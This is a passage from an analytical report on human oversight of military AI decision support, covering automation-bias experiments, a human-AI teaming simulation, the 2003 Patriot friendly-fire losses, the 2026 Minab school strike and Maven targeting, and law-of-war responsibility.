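| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging reviewers. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public more than one time in six. The difference is statistically significant, but the cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

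Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups had about the same amount. That conclusion is doubtful because the count seems to include people whose first answer was already right. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with correct advice, and the 229 counted as aversion make up nearly nine-tenths of those rounds. Yet cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right without help. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

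The cadets hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. They switched almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust. But the advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring description. In a real headquarters, such a description would help only if the tests had resembled current conditions.

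The researchers suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but accept that they cannot prove it. Some of the public may not have been trying, since the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but these measure effort imperfectly. West Point's selection of students could also explain the difference. So could timing, because the cadets took the test after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people, though knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers allowed for the other differences.

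The experiment is weak evidence about combat, partly because nobody was in danger. Participants also looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens a map already labelled by the software has no first opinion. The advice was wrong about half the time. Useful software would err far less often, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check such software less carefully. These last two differences probably make 8.3% too optimistic for a headquarters. The task also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something without being asked.

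### Knowing a little about AI

The public sample came from the precursor to this experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They measured each person's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about experience and familiarity.

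People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. People also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% of the time for those who had got none right.

The curve fits the theory, but switching to an AI's answer is not the same as automation bias. A person who knows they are guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from a program that has been extensively tested. The participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence. When they changed their answer on an AI's advice, the change was right about 50% of the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with a lot. Background still explained very little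 of the overall variation between people, so an army could not use a quiz about AI to pick good reviewers.

Most research on serving officers has examined what they trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. Neither source tested whether officers would spot a wrong recommendation, though those who express caution in a survey may well be careful reviewers.

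### A simulated planning team

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) uses a simulation to explore how trust in a program changes over an operation, which a 12-minute survey cannot show. The simulation involved no real officers or planning software, and the researchers assumed the starting values and the strength of each effect.

In their scenario, a human operator and an AI assistant have an hour to assess a cyberattack on the air defences of a coastal city. The attack would shut down the defences' command servers for 60 minutes so that crewed aircraft could fly in and suppress the remaining defences. It might also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping control. The pair must make a proportionality assessment, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage.

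The model tracks the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation, the operator's trust, the authority delegated to the AI and the operator's mental workload. These affect one another in feedback loops. Good explanations help the operator and the AI learn, and the AI gets more authority when it performs well. More authority also gives the operator more to supervise, and if the workload gets too high, the model reduces the AI's authority and slows the flow of tasks.

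The formula for authority shows how such a team can react too late:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust starts at 0.40, shared understanding at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. If trust then halves to 0.20 and the other values stay the same, authority keeps rising, but at a rate of 0.09.

In the simulation, the first half hour goes fairly well, and the expected advantage slightly outweighs the harm. Trust then collapses faster than the controls can reduce the AI's authority, and the operator abruptly takes it back. The expected advantage outweighs the harm for only 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the planners would have to delay, abandon or replan the attack.

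If real teams behave like this, a staff that gives software more authority as confidence grows may leave it with too much when conditions worsen. A fixed rule, such as withdrawing authority whenever a hospital link is at risk, would take effect sooner. Either way, the operator has to take over when the situation is least clear and catch up while the enemy keeps acting.

The 44% is not an estimate of how often real attacks would be proportionate. It depends partly on an assumption that the military advantage falls when the AI loses authority, although shutting down an air defence network is worth the same whoever planned it. The trust formula is also odd because, as printed, better explanations from the AI appear to lower the operator's trust. This may partly explain why trust collapses.

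### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews supervising Patriot, a largely automated air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. One aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew saw it displayed as coming straight at the battery and fired.

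The board of inquiry found many contributory causes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio query, had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused their training on recognising false alarms.

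The crew also had very little to check the system against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

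The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the board. Hawley, an Army researcher, puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two accounts may count from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, which was an understandable reason not to wait. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

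On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two Patriot batteries had misidentified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to its spokeswoman, quoted in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). The second battery's agreement did not prevent the shootdown, perhaps because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

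The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused any damage. But its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If a system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false, yet the crews had learned to treat every alarm as almost certainly real.

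Hawley traces the problem to well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Automation had also turned operators into supervisors, but the Army kept drilling them in routines. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army admitted that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

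The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. That would help with a system that fires unless somebody stops it. The Tornado's case suggests that control is not enough, because the Patriot crew themselves decided to launch. They lacked a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* also mistook a returning American F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, according to The Washington Times (2025).

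### A reviewer and 50 wrong recommendations

Suppose a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. The table uses invented catch rates to compare how many of the 50 errors different reviewers would miss.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 |
| Sees only the software's own record and catches 10% | 5 | 45 |
| Has independent evidence and catches 80% | 40 | 10 |
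| Has independent evidence, but time to check only 100 recommendations | 4 | 46 |

A person approves the recommendations in three of the four rows, yet the number of errors left ranges from 10 to 46. Suppose the software records a timber lorry as a launcher because of a mislabelled photograph. A reviewer who reads only that record will also see a launcher, but a reviewer with a fresh picture from another sensor has a good chance of seeing the lorry.

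Independent evidence helps reviewers little if they don't have time to check it. If each proper check takes six minutes, 1,000 checks take 100 hours. A reviewer with ten hours can check 100 recommendations. These will contain about five errors, and she will catch four, slightly fewer than the colleague who skims all 1,000 records.

Adding reviewers who all see the same record is inefficient. Even if each one caught a different random 10% of the errors, it would take 16 of them to reduce the errors to the ten that one well-informed reviewer leaves. In practice, they would tend to miss the same errors, so further reviewers might catch almost nothing new.

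A good reviewer must also accept sound recommendations, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. If the well-informed reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 sound recommendations, she loses about 48 of them. That loss may be acceptable when each missed error could kill a family in a lorry, but it would be serious for a ship's crew deciding whether to shoot at incoming missiles.

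### Remedies

Many designers would show the reviewer how confident the software is in each recommendation. This can save a lot of time if the scores are accurate. Suppose half of the 50 errors are among the 100 recommendations with the lowest confidence. The reviewer with ten hours could check those and catch 20 errors instead of four, leaving 30. But a program can give wrong answers high confidence scores, as the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program did. The cadets' response to a sentence about testing suggests that people will act on a reassuring label whether or not it is accurate. Confidence scores are therefore worth displaying only if someone has checked their accuracy in similar conditions.

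Planted errors are recommendations that instructors know are wrong and mix with real ones. Airports use the same method when they add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. It gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, and Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy offers some indirect support for this. It also measures how many errors reviewers catch. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones. Planted errors are much better suited to exercises than to live operations, where a planted target that nobody removed could lead to a real attack.

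A commander might also appoint a reviewer to argue that each recommendation is wrong. A junior officer may find it easier to object when assigned to do so. Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Horowitz and Kahn tested this. A dissenter who sees only the software's record can do little more than ask good questions, so the idea is more promising if the dissenter can order another picture or delay the attack.

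The case for training is stronger but still indirect. The cadets did better than the public, though perhaps for other reasons. After the 2003 Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", which would give crews practice at noticing when the system was wrong. This proved hard to do. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team found that soldiers were completing their training events without reaching the required performance. Conditions like those behind the 2003 losses were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. An army should therefore judge the training by how many errors its crews catch afterwards rather than by the hours they spend on it.

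Requiring a second source has the best support, because it supplies the independent evidence that the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. A link to headquarters or the missing identification codes might have prevented that loss. The second source has to be of a different kind, since two batteries both misidentified White's F/A-18. The requirement also slows attacks and means missing some real targets. If the commander in the coast example required both a camera image and a radio signal before an attack on a launcher, her drones would not attack a crew that kept its radar off. With the convoy due in the morning, she might instead accept an image from a second camera at a different angle, knowing that the same software would interpret both images.

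## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a southern city near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. People had approved the target before launch, so the strike is evidence about how staffs and software prepare and review targets, not about how well swarms work.

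### The dead and the public record

The most detailed account, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, is a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by the Los Angeles Times. It puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final count of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

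Other Iranian figures are higher and inconsistent. In March, state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Iran's mission to the United Nations later gave a combined total of 168 children and teachers, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports the ambassador's March figure as at least 175. The prosecutor's count is probably the most useful because it describes who the dead were.

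Public evidence suggests that the United States fired the missiles. According to The Intercept (2026), the investigative group Bellingcat identified a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war uses. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, one of them at the school. This looks more like a series of aimed strikes than a single missile going astray. President Trump has suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks and that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated, but offered no evidence for either claim. His administration has not publicly accepted responsibility. United Nations investigators have found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

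Much less is certain about what happened inside American headquarters. Admiral Cooper of Central Command, which carried out the strike, ordered an investigation in March, and a general from outside the command submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had apparently not published the report by early December. The report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* is about a different attack, which killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

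The account of the decisions therefore rests largely on unnamed officials. Some were directly involved in the investigation, but they may also have wanted to shift blame to another office, the staffing cuts or the software. Bloomberg and CNN may have spoken to some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school's site was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the wall between the school and the base was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. Bloomberg reports that the walls and separate entrances seem to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls,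 a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to 24ur's *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*. These facts are the best established in the case because outsiders can check them.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and staff reviewed the site several times without updating its entry. Bloomberg describes the analyst's remarks as being about modifications to the site, so it is unclear whether the analyst had recognised a school or had only seen new walls.

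*Minab School Strike*, in The Free Press Journal, cites a New York Times report that planners relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But commercial images already showed the football pitch by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the planners' images were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it. RUSI, a British defence research institute, describes the targeting data as roughly nine years out of date, which fits the first explanation better. Newer images would have solved that problem, but they would not have helped if analysts had failed to recognise the school.

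The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but senior officers ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which cites three CNN sources. The sources say this contributed directly to the strike. It is unclear whether any alert named the Minab site or whether the warnings covered the target list as a whole.

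Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets. The IRGC's naval branch was high on Central Command's list because it could disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. The recommendation would have made sense if the site had still been a naval facility, so the ranking may have worked as designed but relied on a false entry.

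Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review a target before an attack. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout these reviews, according to The New Indian Express. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, it would get past all five about 3% of the time. But if all five rely on the same record, and nothing in it looks wrong, the error will almost certainly get through.

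The Pentagon had civilian-harm teams whose job was to look beyond the target record. It had expanded them after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams map the civilians around a target and suggest ways to attack it that put them in less danger. Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut several of these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

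Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so restoring the nine posts might not have been enough to ensure a review.

### A target every 86 seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By 11 March the total was 5,500, according to The Washington Post (2026), so the pace after the first day averaged roughly one target every three and a half minutes.

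The 86 seconds is the pace of the attacks, not the time anyone had to review a target. Staff did much of the review before the war, when they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days of negotiations collapsing, according to The New Indian Express. The review time for each target depends on how many teams work in parallel. The table shows the average for 1,000 targets if each team works around the clock in shifts.

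| Teams | One day | Three days | Ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 43 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 50 | 1.2 hours | 3.6 hours | 12 hours |

The officials' published accounts do not give the number of teams, so outsiders cannot work out the real figure. The time needed also depends on how much analysts had checked beforehand. Five minutes may be enough for a missile base that somebody confirmed last month, but if nobody has properly examined a site since 2017, rereading the old entry for five minutes will not show whether it is still accurate.

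In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. The strikes could have been safer if staff had spent the saved hours reviewing recent images. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare one record with a recent image. Checking 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist would have needed 25 such days, while the original ten could have finished in two and a half.

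### Bad data, trust in software and haste

Bad data is the best supported of the proposed explanations. Satellite images confirm that the site had changed, and officials' accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. If the database entry had been correct, the school would probably never have been on the target list. The problem is older than Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because their databases did not show the embassy's new location. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

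Bad data explains how the school got onto the target list, but not why it stayed there. Every large database contains some outdated entries, and armed forces review targets partly to find them.

Trust in software might help explain that. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told Bloomberg, though it is not clear why. A person who expects a warning will probably assume the intelligence is sound when none appears, which is a form of automation bias. Investigators concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

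Other officials disagreed, telling The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it probably reflected a common human mistake in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion. The two views overlap, because relying on a program for a check it was not designed to make is also a human mistake. The March accounts came early in the investigation, while Bloomberg's sources could describe its later findings.

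CNN's account is harder to reconcile with the idea that people took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean the intelligence was current. If commanders received alerts that their intelligence was old, the lack of a warning cannot have misled them. But the alerts may have appeared in a different program, or reached senior officers but not the staff using Maven. Only the full report could settle this.

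"AI" is also a vague description of what people trusted, because the officials have not said which part of Maven gave staff false confidence. The false label came from an old database entry, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an image detector mistook the school for a barracks.

Palantir denies that the data in Maven, or the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence, was its responsibility, and says nothing has shown that its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Palantir should have corrected the entry, but a weaker one against the charge that users misunderstood what Maven checked. Palantir employs former senior officers, some of them in Central Command's headquarters, who may have been able to notice the misunderstanding.

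Pressure for speed explains the later stages of the failure best. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which the officials say shortened the time for finalising targets, and CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason for ignoring the warnings. However, staff had also missed the error in reviews long before the rush in February, so a slower campaign might have hit the school too.

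Hegseth's promise of "no stupid rules of engagement" is weak evidence of political pressure. It reveals his attitude, but he made it on 2 March, two days after the strike, so it cannot have influenced what happened. His cuts to the civilian-harm teams are more relevant because they came before the war.

Planners also had a military reason for speed, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Army's report on the Kuwait attack calls Iran's opening barrage the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. But Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. Her argument is persuasive here, because even if strikes on the fleet and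 its missiles could not wait, the strike on one building beside the base probably could have been delayed a day while somebody checked it.

Bad data and haste explain most of what is known about the strike. Over-reliance on Maven probably made the error harder to catch, but its contribution is the least certain of the three.

### What would probably have stopped the strike

The most promising single change is to bar anyone from approving a target with an old record until an analyst has examined a recent picture. The football pitch and play markings had been visible from space for about eight years. According to CNN, the Pentagon's software already warned people about old intelligence, but it did not block approval, so commanders could ignore the warning.

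Even this might have failed, because an analyst who expects a naval base may see one, and Newser's summary of Semafor's report describes the changes in the images as subtle. The rule would be stronger if the analyst had to write down what the building appeared to be before seeing its old label. Participants in the West Point experiment also committed to an answer before they received advice.

Connecting the 2019 system to the main database would have been cheaper, but it would have worked only if the analyst's remarks were clear and someone acted on them. A review by a civilian-harm team was more likely to help, because the team would have asked who used the buildings around the base. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists these teams among recent American safeguards, along with using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is a lawful military objective. Bloomberg reports that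 it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the site. Extra time alone would have helped least, because reviewers could have used it to reread the same entry.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, looking for anything that would disqualify it and flagging inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many were real errors or how many errors the software had missed. The new functions show that Maven could include such a check, but not that Palantir had promised one before the war.

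The added checks still depend on what Maven can access, so if the 2019 remarks remain in a separate system, Maven cannot compare them with the main entry. Commanders in a hurry could also dismiss new warnings, as they reportedly dismissed the old ones.

It is unclear how many other targets had similar errors. If the school was the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the selection was right 99.9% of the time, and the one error still led to more than 150 deaths. There may have been others. About two hours after the school strike, a missile killed 21 people at a gym in Lamerd where a girls' volleyball team was practising, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026). Like the school, the gym was near an Iranian military base. In May, Cooper told a senator that his forces were not investigating reports of civilian casualties outside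 Minab.

Central Command has also limited what its own officers can learn from the school strike. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the command had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review, and that only a handful of officers could see the investigators' interviews. An American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. This may explain the lack of a second inquiry, but not why officers still choosing targets in Iran could not read the interviews.

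## Law and responsibility when machines inform or carry out attacks

The people who approved the Minab strike had the same legal duties as officers working from paper maps. No treaty deals specifically with targeting software or autonomous weapons, so both come under general laws of war that states mostly wrote before either was common. Those laws place duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. When software has proposed the target, or a drone will choose it later, it can be hard to say what those people must still do and who should answer for a mistake.

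### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A naval building that has become a school is therefore a civilian object, even if a database still lists it as naval. If attackers doubt whether a school or house is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it is not.

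A commander may use a program's label as evidence that an object is a launcher, but the treaty sets no confidence score at which that evidence is enough. A score of 0.95 might be enough for a vehicle on a military road but far too low for one in a school yard. The commander also has to know whether her drones can distinguish military objectives from civilian objects where she is sending them. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one. If a drone confuses timber lorries with launchers in fog, using it might be lawful on a clear day but indiscriminate on a foggy one.

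Proportionality concerns the civilians near a genuine target. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to them would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It gives no formula for weighing launchers destroyed against lives lost. The weight the planning tool gives to civilian harm can put the road plan above the hill plan, but even the top plan may cause excessive harm, and an officer has to judge that separately. Lawyers assess her judgement by what she could reasonably have expected at the time, not by how many civilians the attack actually harmed.

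If she releases a swarm, she has to form that expectation before anyone knows which launchers the drones will find. Suppose they make ten attacks, and each carries a 5% chance that two people are close enough to die. The expected toll is 10 × 0.05 × 2, or one death. That might be proportionate for the operation as a whole, and several states, including Britain, declared when they ratified the treaty that they would judge military advantage over the whole of an attack. But the average doesn't show whether a drone should strike a launcher it finds beside a hut where a family is sleeping. Unless the drone has a link to an operator, only a limit in its instructions can stop that attack.

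Article 57 adds precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A crew that appears to be under missile attack can check very little, while planners preparing days ahead to strike a fixed building can usually order a new image of it.

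When a commander relies on software, verifying a target includes finding out when a sensor last observed it and whether anyone has checked it against other evidence. Faster planning may increase what the law requires of her, because if a tool saves her 18 minutes and nothing forces her to launch early, 18 minutes of extra checking become feasible. She would also need a military reason to choose the road plan over the hill plan, since the hill plan is expected to kill fewer civilians.

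The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to meet when a drone is out of contact. Lawyers can disagree about whether releasing a swarm is one attack or whether each later strike is a separate attack. If each strike is separate, it is harder to justify a system in which nobody can reconsider any of them. Either way, the commander has to take precautions before release, for example by shortening the time window or having the drones hold fire when they detect people.

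### Which states these rules bind

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and Australia. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined, so the treaty did not bind the attacker or the defender at Minab. Customary law bound them both, because it applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it.

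The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in a 2005 study that distinction, proportionality and precautions are part of customary international law. The United States accepts the core of each rule but has disputed details. Until 2023, for instance, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status.

Article 36 of the treaty requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. It is less clear that customary international law requires such a review, although the United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy.

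Legal weapons reviews are poorly suited to software. If engineers update a drone's detection model after a review, the review may no longer describe the weapon. A state may also decide that a mapping program is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare and so never review it, even if officers take most of their targets from it.

In October 2026 the Pentagon told its lawyers to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and to share completed reviews between services (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Ten days is reasonable for a jammer much like one lawyers have already examined, but it would be enough for a weapon that identifies its own targets only if testers had already tried it in fog, near buses and with its link cut.

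### What command responsibility covers

Armies say that a commander is responsible for everything her unit does, but criminal courts require more before they hold her liable. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under her effective command and control if three conditions are met. The crimes must result from her failure to control those forces properly. She must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes. She must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop them, or to refer the matter to the authorities for prosecution.

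These conditions are demanding even when the subordinates are human. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders, rapes and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not given enough weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which can make commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates, does not cover the actions of a drone. Crimes under the Statute normally require intent and knowledge, which a drone lacks, so its attack on a bus is not a subordinate's crime that the commander failed to prevent. She also cannot refer the drone to a prosecutor. Article 28 still applies to her human subordinates. If a staff officer deliberately deletes the exclusion zone around a village so that the drones will attack it,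 and the commander finds out and does nothing, she may be liable for his crime.

The commander's own decision to attack comes under different rules. If she releases the drones intending them to hit the village, she is directly guilty. If she honestly but carelessly believes there is no village, the ICC would probably not convict her, because she would lack the necessary intent. Oddly, she can be guilty of a war crime for being careless about what her soldiers are planning, but probably not for being equally careless about what her drones will do, even if the same people die.

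National law can punish carelessness. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. Its regional commander said the term "war crime" typically applies to intentional acts. National law may be the only realistic route to a prosecution over Minab. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

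### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than the wording of statutes. A responsibility gap is the claimed situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerned learning machines in general. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it.
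2. A machine that learns changes the rules it follows while people are using it.
3. Neither its makers nor its operators can then foresee or control everything it does.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody is fairly responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. He argued that fighting a war justly requires somebody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that nobody could be in this case. The programmers may have warned that the machine could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are theirs. The commander ordered the launch but did not control the choice of target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

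Most current drones do not learn in the way Matthias described, because engineers train the detector beforehand and it stays the same during a flight. But the engineers cannot list every object that the detector will mistake for a launcher, so a weaker version of his claim about foresight still holds.

The most common reply is that a commander can foresee the risk without foreseeing the particular error. If tests suggest that each of her drones has a 1% chance of failing, she can work out the risk for the whole group and is responsible for accepting it. Officers accept similar risks with artillery, since some shells always fall short. Sparrow could answer that a shell does not select its target, and that if the risk was small and worth taking, the commander did nothing wrong and the responsibility gap remains. But a well-maintained bomb whose fin breaks leaves the same gap, and few people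 conclude that all bombs are unethical. The reply is weaker when nobody has measured the failure rate, although releasing the drones without finding out is itself a fault.

Another reply is that several people can share responsibility without reducing each other's blame. If an engineer hides a defect and an officer skips a check that would have revealed it, each is fully to blame for what they did. Critics worry that each person will point to the others until nobody is held responsible, which assumes that blame is a fixed quantity to divide up. Courts may find it hard to prove each person's fault, but that doesn't mean nobody was at fault.

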